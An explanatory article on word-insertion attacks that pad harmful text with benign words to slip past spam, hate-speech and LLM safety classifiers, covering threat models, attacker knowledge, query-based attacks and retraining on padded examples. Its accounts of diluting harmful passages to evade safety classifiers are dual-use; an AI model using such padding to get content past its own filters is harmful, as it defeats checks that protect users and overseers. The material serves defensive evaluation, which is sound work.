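# Training text classifiers to withstand added benign words, and what to assume about the attacker

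## How added words change a text classifier's verdict

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and social media platforms use them to catch hate speech, threats and other abuse. These filters usually have two classes, harmful and acceptable. A word-insertion attack adds words to a harmful text, and changes nothing else, so that the classifier accepts it. The added words are benign words (early work on spam calls them "good words"), which make the classifier more likely to accept a text.

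Spammers were padding their messages in this way by the mid-2000s, and researchers later found the same weakness in detectors of hate speech and toxic comments. Training can reduce the weakness, but every training method makes assumptions about the attacker, such as how many words the attacker will add and whether the attacker knows how the operator trained the filter. The methods differ mainly in how much they assume. A filter trained against a weak attacker may fail against a stronger one, and training for an attacker with no limits may make the filter block a lot of innocent mail.

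### Word weights and a threshold

Many simple text filters ignore word order. They treat a text as a "bag of words", keeping a count of each word and discarding its position. Naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, estimates from labelled examples how often each word occurs in each class. It then combines the words of a new message as if each occurred independently of the others, given the class. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the result as a sum:

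log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is the weight of one word. A word more frequent in spam has a positive weight, a word more frequent in legitimate mail has a negative one, and a word equally frequent in both has a weight of zero.

A small training set shows where such weights come from. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, train a classifier on five short film reviews, three negative and two positive, and test it on the review "predictable with no fun". They add one to every word count so that a word missing from one class does not get a probability of zero there. In log odds of a negative review, the three-to-two majority of negative reviews contributes 0.41, "predictable" and "no" contribute 0.53 each, and "fun"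 contributes -0.85. The classifier skips "with" because it is not in the training reviews. The total is 0.62, which is above zero, so the classifier labels the review negative. "Powerful" occurs once in the training set, in a positive review, and its weight is also -0.85. Adding that word to the test review would bring the total to -0.23 and reverse the verdict.

Logistic regression has the same form, but it learns all the weights together, choosing them to separate the two classes as well as possible. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*). The sum, z, is again a log odds, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^-z), turns it into a probability. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

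Either method gives each text a harm score, and the filter flags the text when the score exceeds a threshold. For example, a toy spam filter might check only whether each word is present, so repeating a word has no effect. It has a bias of -1.0, a threshold of 0 and the following weights.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| cheap | +1.5 |
| pills | +2.0 |
| now | +0.3 |
| meeting | -0.9 |
| attached | -0.8 |
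| minutes | -0.7 |
| regards | -0.6 |

"Cheap pills now" scores 1.5 + 2.0 + 0.3 - 1.0 = 2.8, a probability of 0.94, so the filter flags it. If the sender adds "meeting", "attached", "minutes" and "regards", the score falls by 3.0 to -0.2, a probability of 0.45, and the message passes. The original words still contribute 3.8, but the added words and the bias together contribute -4.0. Adding only three of the four words would not be enough, since even the strongest three leave the score at 0.4.

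The operator could lower the threshold to -0.5 and catch this message, but the filter would then also flag every acceptable message that scores between -0.5 and 0. These are false positives, and too many of them make a filter useless. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, but usually lowers precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. An attacker can still get under the new threshold by adding one more benign word with enough weight.

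Real filters have far more such words. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled, with just under 290,000 features, most of them words. They set each filter to a false positive rate of 10% and scaled its weights so that added words with weights totalling -1 would get the median blocked spam message past it. The most negative weight was -0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and -0.63 in the logistic regression filter, so a single word could supply nearly two thirds of the total needed to get past the logistic regression filter. Yet on ordinary mail, logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. Accuracy on unaltered messages is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will withstand added words.

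Lowd and Meek estimated that an attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding about 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression, and far fewer if the attacker could send test messages. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Whether a word is benign therefore depends on the filter and the mail it was trained on, rather than on the word's meaning.

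### The asymmetry between the classes

In many tasks, added evidence should change the verdict. A film review with one complaint and ten compliments is favourable, and a classifier should label it that way. Harmful text is different, since a single threat makes a long friendly letter a threatening one. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about hate speech. Adding hateful material to ordinary speech turns it into hate speech, but adding harmless material to hate speech may leave it as hateful as before.

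A sum of weights cannot express this. Suppose someone adds "cheap pills now" to the innocent message "meeting minutes attached, regards", which the toy filter scores at -4.0. The result contains the same seven words as the padded spam, so it gets the same score of -0.2. A person would correctly label both messages as advertisements for pills, but the filter lets the innocent words offset the advertisement.

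The "may" in the claim about hate speech matters because surrounding words sometimes change what a harmful sentence amounts to, as when a moderator quotes an insult in order to condemn it. A good classifier therefore cannot ignore everything harmless. Despite the asymmetry, not every alarming word should count heavily. Gröndahl and colleagues added a curse word to friendly sentences and submitted them to Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments. The score of "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82, although the sentence remained a compliment. Unlike hateful content, a rude word may not make a text hateful, and a filter that relies on single words can flag harmless text as well as miss harmful text.

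### Other ways to mislead a filter

Word insertion is one of several ways to get a harmful text past a classifier, and a defence against one may not work against another. Substitution replaces a word that signals harm with a synonym, and misspelling disguises it with swapped letters or look-alike characters. Both remove evidence the filter could have used. If a spammer misspells "pills" and the toy filter ignores the unknown word, the message's score drops by 2.0 to 0.8. A spelling corrector could restore the lost weight, but it would not help against the four benign words, which are correctly spelled. Insertion leaves the whole original message in place, so a defence can still look for it.

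Experiments support the distinction. Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate speech classifiers from earlier work, some of which used whole words as features and others short strings of characters. Deleting the spaces between words reduced every word-based classifier's F1 score on hate speech (a single figure that combines precision and recall) to 0.01 or less, while the two character-based classifiers stayed above 0.5. The character-based classifiers had no such advantage against added words. Their F1 fell from 0.75 to about 0.5, a larger drop than for some of the word-based classifiers.

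Papers name these attacks differently, which can mislead anyone comparing claims. In the test set for *ContiGuard* (2026), a system for detecting toxic text as evasion techniques change, "insert" means putting stray characters inside a word. The attacks that correspond to word insertion are "distract", which puts distracting words around the text, and "auth", which puts authoritative-sounding text around it.

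Word insertion leaves the filter's weights as they are, but an attacker who tampers with the training data changes them and can leave the message alone. Lowd and Meek note that some of the users who labelled their Hotmail messages may have mislabelled them maliciously. Enough of these false labels would shift the weights.

### From word counts to neural networks

Neural classifiers can represent combinations of words, which a plain sum cannot, but they still have to reduce a text of any length to one verdict. That step lets harmless words interfere with harmful ones. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks* describes a simple design that represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, averages the embeddings, and passes the average through further layers to a decision. Averaging creates a second route for the attack, because even a word of weight zero, which would not change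 a sum, reduces the share of every other word. If the toy filter averaged its weights instead of adding them, "cheap pills now" would score 3.8/3 - 1.0 = 0.27 and the filter would flag it, but four added words of weight zero would bring the score to 3.8/7 - 1.0 = -0.46. Added words can thus offset the harmful words or dilute them, and in a neural classifier they may do both.

Language models combine evidence through attention, which weights the parts of a text in proportions that sum to one. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) examined six language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. As the researchers surrounded a harmful passage with more neutral text, the passage's share of the attention behind the verdict fell by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the models' internal scores for "unsafe" and "safe" narrowed. When they filled the same length with copies of the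 harmful passage instead, the gap did not narrow systematically. Length alone still reduced recall somewhat, but dilution reduced it much more. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) had found a similar pattern in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When asked to list the harmful sentences in a numbered series, the models found a smaller share of them as the number of harmless sentences grew. Neither experiment chose its filler to look benign to the model being tested, so both measure dilution more than the effect of text chosen to offset the harmful passage.

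In an earlier direct test on neural networks, Gröndahl and colleagues appended between 10 and 50 common English words to hateful posts. The F1 score of one recurrent network, a type that processes words in order, fell from 0.70 to 0.27. The score of another network, which combined convolutional and recurrent layers, fell from 0.69 to 0.18 on one dataset but only from 0.76 to 0.64 on another, so the training data mattered as well as the design. Retraining on padded posts recovered much of the loss in most cases. One classifier, a logistic regression model with separate classes for hateful, offensive and ordinary speech, was barely affected. Its training data consisted mostly of offensive posts, and everyday words seldom indicate offensive speech, so adding them did little to move a post out of the hateful class.

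By 2023 most toxicity detectors used transformers, the attention-based networks that also underlie language models. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*, tested 14 openly available detectors in English by adding positive words to the phrase "I hate you", or to a slightly longer insult where a detector gave the first phrase a score below 0.5. Three of the detectors, built on the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, gave these toxicity scores:

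| Detector built on | No added words | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words | 7 words | 9 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| RoBERTa | 0.857 | 0.743 | 0.415 | 0.170 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| BERT | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.592 | 0.548 | 0.494 | 0.303 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the ELECTRA detector accepted the phrase after two added words, the RoBERTa detector after three and the BERT detector after seven. If the scores are read as probabilities, the RoBERTa detector's fall from 0.857 to 0.132 is a drop of about 3.7 in log odds, somewhat more than the drop the four benign words cause in the toy filter's score. The scores did not always fall steadily. In another of the detectors, the first added word raised the score from 0.88 to 1.00, and the fourth brought it down to 0.11. A word has no fixed weight in a neural network because its effect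 depends on the words around it, so nobody can predict the result of adding a word from a list of word weights.

The test phrase was so short that nine added words made up three quarters of the padded text, and one phrase is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on real posts. The detectors also differed widely. One detector's score dropped below 0.5 only after 23 added words, while another's was still high after 252, when the text reached the model's length limit. Perspective's score hardly changed, from 0.899 after one added word to 0.853 after sixteen, although Berezin and colleagues count it among the vulnerable systems. The experiment does show that moving from word counts to transformers had not removed the weakness. It remains widespread in 2026. Across 15 safety classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that recall of harmful text fell by about 50 percentage points on average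 as the neutral text around it grew, while acceptable text passed about as often as before.

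## Stating what the attacker can do and know

A claim that a filter withstands added words means little until its developer says how many words, of what kind and chosen by whom. These details belong in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) regard the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can properly test a claim without it. Some attack will always succeed if the attacker may rewrite the whole message. Once a developer states a limit, critics know what would refute the claim. An attack that adds 40 words does not refute a claim about 20, although it may show that the filter has little practical use.

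### What to specify

The attacker usually wants to get harmful text accepted, but attackers differ in how many messages they need to get through. A spammer wants as many as possible to pass, while someone threatening a particular person may need only one. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call the first kind of attack indiscriminate and the second targeted. A filter that stops 95% of padded messages may be adequate against the spammer but useless against the person making threats, who can try again with different words.

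A threat model must also state whether the attacker can only add words or can delete, replace and misspell them too. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) assumes that the attacker only makes additions to Android malware, where removing code may break the program. Spammers have more freedom, since a reader still understands a misspelled "pills". For text, an additions-only model therefore covers only one of the sender's methods of attack.

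The insertion budget is the largest number of words the attacker may add. It can also be set as a share of the original length, since ten added words triple the length of a five-word insult but hardly change a newsletter. For a filter that ignores repetition, such as the toy filter, the budget should count distinct words. The usual reason for assuming a limit is that padding makes the message less effective, since a sales pitch buried in unrelated text sells less. That reason is weaker when the sender can hide the padding from the reader, for instance as white text on a white background.

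Given a budget of k words, a natural measure of robustness is the share of harmful texts that the filter still flags after the worst addition of up to k words. For a text x, a harm score s and a threshold t, the filter withstands the attack if

s(x + w) > t for every permitted addition w of at most k words.

This is easy to check for a classifier that sums word weights, because the worst words an attacker can add are the ones with the most negative weights. An exact check is usually impractical for a neural network, so researchers estimate the worst case by running attacks, and a weak attack makes the filter look more robust than it is.

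A bag-of-words model ignores where words appear, but a neural network may respond differently to words placed before, after or inside the harmful text. Many models also cut off their input at a fixed length. If the attacker can put enough text at the front, the harmful part may be cut off, so an attack that only adds words can have the same effect as deleting the harmful ones.

Some threat models restrict the attacker to adding text that reads naturally. A defence that works only against such text is weaker than one that works against any addition. It is also a mistake to assume that the attacker will add a conspicuous list of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek considered detecting such lists in 2005 and concluded that a sender could easily disguise them with paragraphs from the web or sentences from a language model. Language models can now easily write natural-sounding text.

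The number of queries, or test messages, that an attacker is willing to send depends on what a successful attack is worth. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for a spammer who then gets 10 million messages through, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The threat model should also state what each query reveals. A score is more useful to an attacker than a verdict, because it shows whether a single added word helped even when the filter still flags the message.

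Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters, and the classifier's feedback. For a filter trained to resist attack, the list should also cover the defence, including which padded messages the operator trained on and what budget the operator assumed the attacker had. The usual labels, white-box and black-box, distinguish attackers only by whether they know the parameters, and either kind may be unaware of the defence.

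### Knowledge of the defence and assumptions about the attack

What the attacker knows about the defence is separate from what the defender assumes about the attack. Suppose an operator retrains a filter on spam padded with up to 20 words from a fixed list. The operator has assumed that attackers will add words, no more than 20, and only from that list. This assumption fails if a spammer uses other words, even without knowing about the retraining. If the spammer avoids the listed words after finding out what they are, the defence has also failed to stay secret. A defence can rest on strong assumptions without depending on secrecy. For example, a proof that covers every addition of up to three words holds even against an attacker who has read it, but it does not cover longer additions.

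Early work on spam assumed that the attacker knew the filter well but did not know about the defence. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering as a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer. The spammer knows all the filter's parameters and gets each message through with the set of changes that carries the smallest total penalty. In the simplest version, each added word carries a penalty of one unit and a message that passes is worth 20, so the spammer adds at most 20 words. However, the spammer believes that the operator has not anticipated these changes.

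The operator, who has anticipated it, adjusts the filter to undo the expected changes. For each incoming message x′ that could be a disguise, the adjusted filter estimates how likely spam is to arrive in that form:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for false positives, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It recovered just as fully when the attacker could add up to 200 characters instead of 20 words.

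This success relies on the spammer making exactly the changes the operator expects. The expected disguise contains no unnecessary words, so a message padded well past the threshold doesn't match the expected disguise of any spam message. According to the formula, the adjusted filter would treat such a message much as the ordinary filter does, and accept it. A spammer could therefore defeat the adjustment by adding a few more words than necessary, either deliberately or through carelessness, without knowing about the adjustment.

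Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides respond to each other over many rounds, with the spammer learning a new approximation of the filter each time. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, because words that the spammer used heavily stopped being benign, then became benign again after the spammer dropped them.

Later defences are meant to rely on weaker assumptions about the attack. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that a defence built against changes to characters, words or whole sentences may fail when the attacker works at a different level. Their defence assumes only that the altered text keeps the meaning of the original and that the detector would have caught the original. A language model rewrites each incoming text in several ways that preserve its meaning, and the detector's average score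 across these versions determines the verdict. Even these broad assumptions fit word insertion imperfectly. If a sender surrounds a threat with friendly sentences, a faithful rewrite will keep the friendly content, which may still lower the score.

### What knowledge is worth to an attacker

Lowd and Meek objected that Dalvi and colleagues had given the spammer unrealistically complete knowledge of the filter. In their study of good word attacks, they measured how well an attacker could do with less knowledge. They used the two Hotmail filters from the previous section, naive Bayes and logistic regression (which they call maximum entropy). Both learned from 500,000 messages and had a false positive rate of 10%, and the test messages came from different users in the following week. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past the filter, with the average number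 of queries in brackets.

| Attacker's access | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| Queries, simpler attack | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Queries, stronger attack | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

Letting the attacker query the filter cut the number of added words needed by a factor of about four against naive Bayes and about 17 against maximum entropy. Maximum entropy took more added words to evade than naive Bayes when the attacker had to guess, but fewer when the attacker could query it, because it gave some words very large negative weights. An operator's choice between the two filters would therefore depend on whether the threat model allowed queries.

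The figures for an attacker without queries are somewhat generous to the attacker. Lowd and Meek took word lists from four public collections of English, and the table reports the best list for each filter. Using words from news articles, an attacker needed 112 against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. Using words from posts on the Usenet discussion network, the attacker needed 149 against maximum entropy but 257 against naive Bayes. An attacker with no feedback would not know which list to use, or that random dictionary words backfire. All of these counts are estimates based on the average weights of the words on each list, and they assume the filter does not change during the attack. Lowd and Meek recommended frequent retraining as the remedy.

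In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) also ask, more generally, how much an attacker has to find out. Their attacker starts with one flagged message and one accepted message and can submit others to see whether the filter accepts them. Each change to the attacker's ideal message makes it less desirable to the attacker, who wants the most desirable version that the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek ask whether the attacker can find that version with a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the size of the filter's description.

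For filters that add up weights for the words present, they proved that an attacker can always find a version of the message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if every change counts equally. But working out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An attacker can therefore get close to the best attack without reconstructing the filter, and a defence that only prevents full reconstruction may offer little protection.

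In a test on filters trained on the Hotmail data, the attacker could add words or disguise existing ones. When the attacker knew 23,000 English words that the filters used, the typical attack took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 34 changes against naive Bayes and 12 against maximum entropy, and needed about a tenth as many queries. Partial knowledge of the vocabulary was therefore nearly as good as full knowledge, at least against maximum entropy. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the search could not start because changing words in the message body was not enough to change the verdict.

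Herzog and colleagues recently compared attacks on malware detectors, many of which also work from an unordered set of features. Their attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one. The table gives the average share of previously detected malware that got past the detectors under each attack. The averages leave out monotone classifiers, whose scores cannot fall when an attacker adds something.

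| Attacker's knowledge and method | Average evasion |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the features, random additions | 62.3% |
| Knows the features, random additions | 82.8% |
| Knows the features, queries the detector (two attacks) | 61.3% and 89.5% |
| Knows the model's parameters | 96.4% |

More knowledge generally helped attackers, but one query attack did slightly worse than blind random additions. Because the method also matters, withstanding one attack does not show that a filter is safe from every attacker with the same access. The blind attackers also had an advantage over a spammer with a dictionary, since everything they added came from harmless apps. If such additions already succeed most of the time, keeping the model secret cannot provide much security.

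### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Relying on a secret design instead is called "security by obscurity". For a filter, Kerckhoffs's principle means the operator should assume the attacker knows how the filter works and how it was trained to resist attack.

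There are practical reasons to assume that the attacker knows the model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that an insider could leak the model, or someone with a device that runs it could recover it from the software. The exact parameters and training data may be harder to obtain than the algorithm, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a study of systems that flag unusual activity, notes that an attacker can often collect similar data and learn almost the same model. The word lists from public English had much the same effect against the Hotmail filters. Some operators also use openly published detectors, whose parameters anyone can download.

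The analogy with cryptography is imperfect, because an ordinary classifier has no key. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep some information secret, but they say the defender should be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker should not be able to extract it through queries. A filter's word weights meet neither condition, because retraining naive Bayes on the same mail produces the same weights, since the method only counts words, and the query attacks show how much an attacker can learn from verdicts alone.

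Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a neural network with a secret component. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the data and can see the network's outputs, but has no direct access to the secret component. The proposal does not address an attacker who obtains the secret. Fresh randomness for each message is another possible secret, which Carlini and colleagues accept as long as the attacker is assumed to know how the system generates it. But Lowd and Meek warned that an attacker could average out a spam filter's random verdicts by sending more test messages, and that the randomness would cause extra mistakes on ordinary mail.

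The main argument against the principle is that few operators will meet the attacker it describes. Most spammers do not have the filter's weights, and Lowd and Meek's results show that withholding them makes attacks harder. A defence against a fully informed attacker may also catch less spam or block more legitimate mail than the operator's situation requires. Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a defence should shape its evaluation, and that protecting one spam filter from outsiders differs from measuring its worst possible behaviour. But they reject the assumption that attackers will be unaware of the defence, and consider success against such attackers a bare minimum. Whoever designs the tests has to decide how much the weakness of real attackers should count in a defence's favour.

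*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives another argument about making a design public. It models hackers who choose which systems to examine, some of whom report the flaws they find while others exploit them. Closed systems cost more to examine, so they mainly attract hackers who expect a large reward, and exploiting a flaw usually pays better than reporting it. The paper proves that, with enough hackers, malicious ones are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and it counts a reported flaw as a success because the owner can then fix it.

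That last condition is doubtful for word insertion. An operator can retrain a filter after someone reports a set of benign words, but other words will still have negative weights, so publishing the filter may help attackers more than it helps the operator. Keeping the filter secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which limits what a defender may rely on but does not require the defender to publish anything. An operator can keep the weights private and limit test messages while still designing the filter as if the attacker knew everything. The claim of robustness then does not depend on any protection that secrecy adds.

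### Evaluating several scenarios

In Biggio and colleagues' framework, the designer describes several plausible attackers before deploying the classifier, simulates each one and measures the damage. Each description covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Capability includes how many messages the attacker controls, which features the attacker can change, and whether the attacker can influence the training data as well as the messages the classifier later receives. The designer uses these assumptions to work out the attacker's best strategy, then builds a test set based on that strategy. The designer can then change one assumption at a time to see how much the result depends on it.

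One example is a spam filter whose features record whether each word is present. The attacker knows the features, the weights and the threshold, and can change up to a fixed number of words in each spam message, either by inserting benign words or by disguising suspicious ones. Knowing the training data would not help, since the attacker already has the weights. The best strategy is to start with the word changes that lower the spam score most.

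Biggio and colleagues trained logistic regression and support vector machines, which both assign a weight to each word, on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. They repeated the test with increasing budgets, meaning the number of words the attacker could change. Their measure, which combined recall at every false positive rate up to 10%, fell to zero at budgets between 30 and 50 words. Testing a range of budgets shows how quickly each filter fails, which testing one budget would not. The attacker could disguise words as well as insert them, so the results do not show what insertion alone would achieve.

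### A threat model for the toy filter

The toy filter from the previous section is simple enough to evaluate completely. A threat model for it could look like this.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get as many spam messages accepted as possible |
| Permitted changes | Add words, leaving every original word as it is |
| Budget | Up to four different words, with results for each smaller number |
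| Position | Anywhere |
| Readability | No requirement |
| Queries | Unlimited verdicts and scores |
| Training data | The attacker knows it but cannot add to it or change its labels |
| Model | The attacker knows the features, weights, bias and threshold |
| Defence | The attacker knows of any retraining or other precaution, and the budget it assumes |

Several of these entries are less demanding for the operator than they look. The filter ignores word order, so choosing where to put the added words gives the attacker no advantage. Queries don't help the attacker either, because the attacker can calculate every score from the weights. The entries that restrict the attacker are the budget, the ban on changing original words and the ban on tampering with the training data. The operator needs a reason to believe each of these assumptions.

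Under these assumptions, the worst attack is to add "meeting", "attached", "minutes" and "regards", in order from the most negative weight to the least negative. Ignoring order and repetition, the filter flags six of the seven messages that can be formed from the three words with positive weights, "cheap", "pills" and "now". The seventh, "now" by itself, scores -0.7 and passes.

| Words added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
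|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages still flagged, out of 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The filter still catches only "cheap pills" and "cheap pills now" when the attacker can add three words. A developer who tested only those two messages could truthfully report that the filter caught every message tested at a budget of three, although it misses four of the six possible messages at that budget. The result also depends on which changes are permitted. If the attacker could misspell "pills" as well as add words, two changes would be enough to get any of the six messages through.

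## Retraining on messages with added words

Benign words get their negative weights from the training data, so the simplest remedy is to change that data. To retrain on attacked messages, the operator adds benign words to harmful training examples, keeps the harmful label, and trains the filter again. In the toy filter's training data, "meeting" would then occur in more of the spam, so it would count less as evidence of legitimate mail. Many papers call this adversarial training, but that name also covers a more compute-intensive method that searches for the worst possible additions at every training step.

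### The procedure

An operator might carry it out as follows.

1. Set aside some labelled messages of both classes and keep them out of training.
2. Build a list of benign words, either from the filter's most negative weights, from test queries, or by comparing word frequencies in legitimate mail and spam.
3. Choose some of the harmful training messages and add words drawn at random from the list, with a fresh draw for each message.
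4. Keep the harmful label on the padded messages.
5. Decide how much the padded messages should count, for example by duplicating them.
6. Train the filter on the padded and unpadded messages together.
7. Try several mixes and keep the one that works best on the messages set aside, both with and without padding.
8. Search for words that are benign to the new filter, and repeat.

The fresh draws prevent the filter from learning to recognise one fixed block of text. Keeping the label is justified only if the message is still harmful after the words are added. This is clear for an advertisement, but less clear for an insult, because the added words might turn it into a quotation. The last step is needed because one round deals only with words that the old filter treated as benign.

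### Effect on the word weights

For a naive Bayes filter, which gets its weights by counting, simple arithmetic shows what each choice does. Suppose that each of the toy filter's four benign words occurs in 10% of legitimate messages. "Meeting" has a weight of -0.9, so it must occur in about 4.1% of spam, because log(0.041/0.10) is about -0.9. The operator now pads a share a of the spam messages, drawing k words for each from a list of L. If p is a word's original rate in spam, its new rate is

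p′ = p + a × (k/L) × (1 - p)

and its new weight is log(p′/0.10). "Cheap", "pills" and "now" keep their weights because they are not on the list. The table gives the results when the operator pads half of the spam.

| Words added to each padded message | meeting | attached | minutes | regards | Score of "cheap pills now" with all four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | -0.90 | -0.80 | -0.70 | -0.60 | -0.20 |
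| 10 from a list of 1,000 | -0.79 | -0.70 | -0.61 | -0.52 | 0.19 |
| 50 from a list of 1,000 | -0.44 | -0.37 | -0.31 | -0.24 | 1.44 |
| 100 from a list of 1,000 | -0.12 | -0.08 | -0.03 | +0.02 | 2.60 |
| 2 from a list of 4 | +1.03 | +1.04 | +1.06 | +1.07 | 7.00 |

Adding ten words from a long list hardly changes any one weight, but the four small changes together are enough to get the advertisement flagged again. A longer list covers more of the words an attacker might use, but each word then turns up in fewer padded messages. To get the same effect, the operator has to add more words per message or pad more messages. With a very short list, each word turns up in so many padded messages that it can become evidence of spam.

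The same settings affect rare words much more than common ones. If a word occurs in 1% of legitimate messages and 0.41% of spam, its weight also starts at -0.9, but adding ten words from the list of 1,000 raises it to -0.10.

The operator could pad legitimate messages in the same way. Both rates then rise, and a benign word's weight moves towards zero but never becomes positive. With 100 words from the list of 1,000, the weight of "meeting" would be -0.49 instead of -0.12, and the padded advertisement would score about 1.1 instead of 2.6. Legitimate messages are then less likely to be flagged, but the filter catches padded spam by a smaller margin. Padding both classes also suits systems that attach extra text to everything they check. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests whether safety classifiers for language models give the same verdict on a text, safe or unsafe, after the system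 appends retrieved documents.

If the operator adds padded copies of spam and keeps the originals, spam makes up more of the training data. Under naive Bayes, doubling the amount of spam adds log 2, or 0.69, to every message's score, so the filter catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. The operator then has to reset the threshold before comparing the new filter with the old one.

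Logistic regression has no such simple formula because it learns all its weights together. Retraining on padded spam may raise the weight of "pills" as well as reduce the influence of "meeting", since "pills" still separates the padded spam from legitimate mail.

### Experiments on spam filters

Lowd and Meek tried one round of retraining on their two Hotmail filters. They took lists of 1,000 words found by querying the filters and added random words from a list to each spam message, one at a time. They stopped as soon as the message got past the filter, and used the original message if 100 words were not enough. Stopping early made the test harder for the defence because the padded examples contained fewer of the attacker's words.

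Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages into two halves. In the first half, they padded the spam, left the legitimate messages alone, and added all 5,000 messages to the 500,000 used in the original training. The new messages made up only about 1% of the total, so the researchers tried including up to 100 copies of each, enough to match the number of original messages. They kept the number of copies that gave the best results on padded and unpadded test messages, counted equally. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked in the second half than the original filter did under no attack. A negative figure means it blocked more.

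| Filter and search used to find the words | Padded spam, before retraining | Padded spam, after retraining | Unpadded spam, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, simpler search | 62.52% | -0.02% | -0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, stronger search | 87.22% | -1.38% | -1.38% |
| Maximum entropy, simpler search | 99.76% | -0.30% | -0.60% |
| Maximum entropy, stronger search | 99.94% | 0.15% | -0.90% |

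Retraining removed almost all of the loss, even for the maximum entropy filter, which had let nearly all the padded spam through. However, the words added to the training and test messages came from the same lists, and Lowd and Meek don't describe a new search for words against the retrained filters. A spammer who repeated the search might have found other words that worked. The small gains on unpadded spam may also have had little to do with padding. The added messages came from the same week and the same group of users as the test messages, while the original training messages were older and came from other people.

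Spammers can also camouflage spam by combining it with passages from legitimate messages. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006) tested this in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, using about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones. According to a summary by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, four filters were up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail but only 50% to 75% accurate on camouflaged messages. Some of the camouflaged messages contained twice as much spam as legitimate text, and others the reverse. Training on equal numbers of normal and camouflaged messages, with every camouflaged message labelled as spam, improved accuracy on the camouflaged ones.

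Jorgensen and colleagues then varied the number of words added in training. They sorted 36,674 messages by date into 11 batches, trained filters on each batch and tested them on the next. Their list of words to add contained the 1,000 words with the highest ratio of frequency in legitimate mail to frequency in spam, calculated from the whole collection. Each filter used only 500 features, which included about a tenth of the added words. They added up to 500 words to half of the test spam and set each filter's threshold to give a precision of 0.9.

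The next table compares recall under the heaviest attack with and without retraining. The figures in the last column are calculated from the percentage gains that Jorgensen and colleagues report, such as 32.1% for logistic regression.

| Filter | No attack | 500 words added, ordinary training | 500 words added, 10 words in half the training spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 | about 0.75 |
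| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 | about 0.69 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 | about 0.66 |

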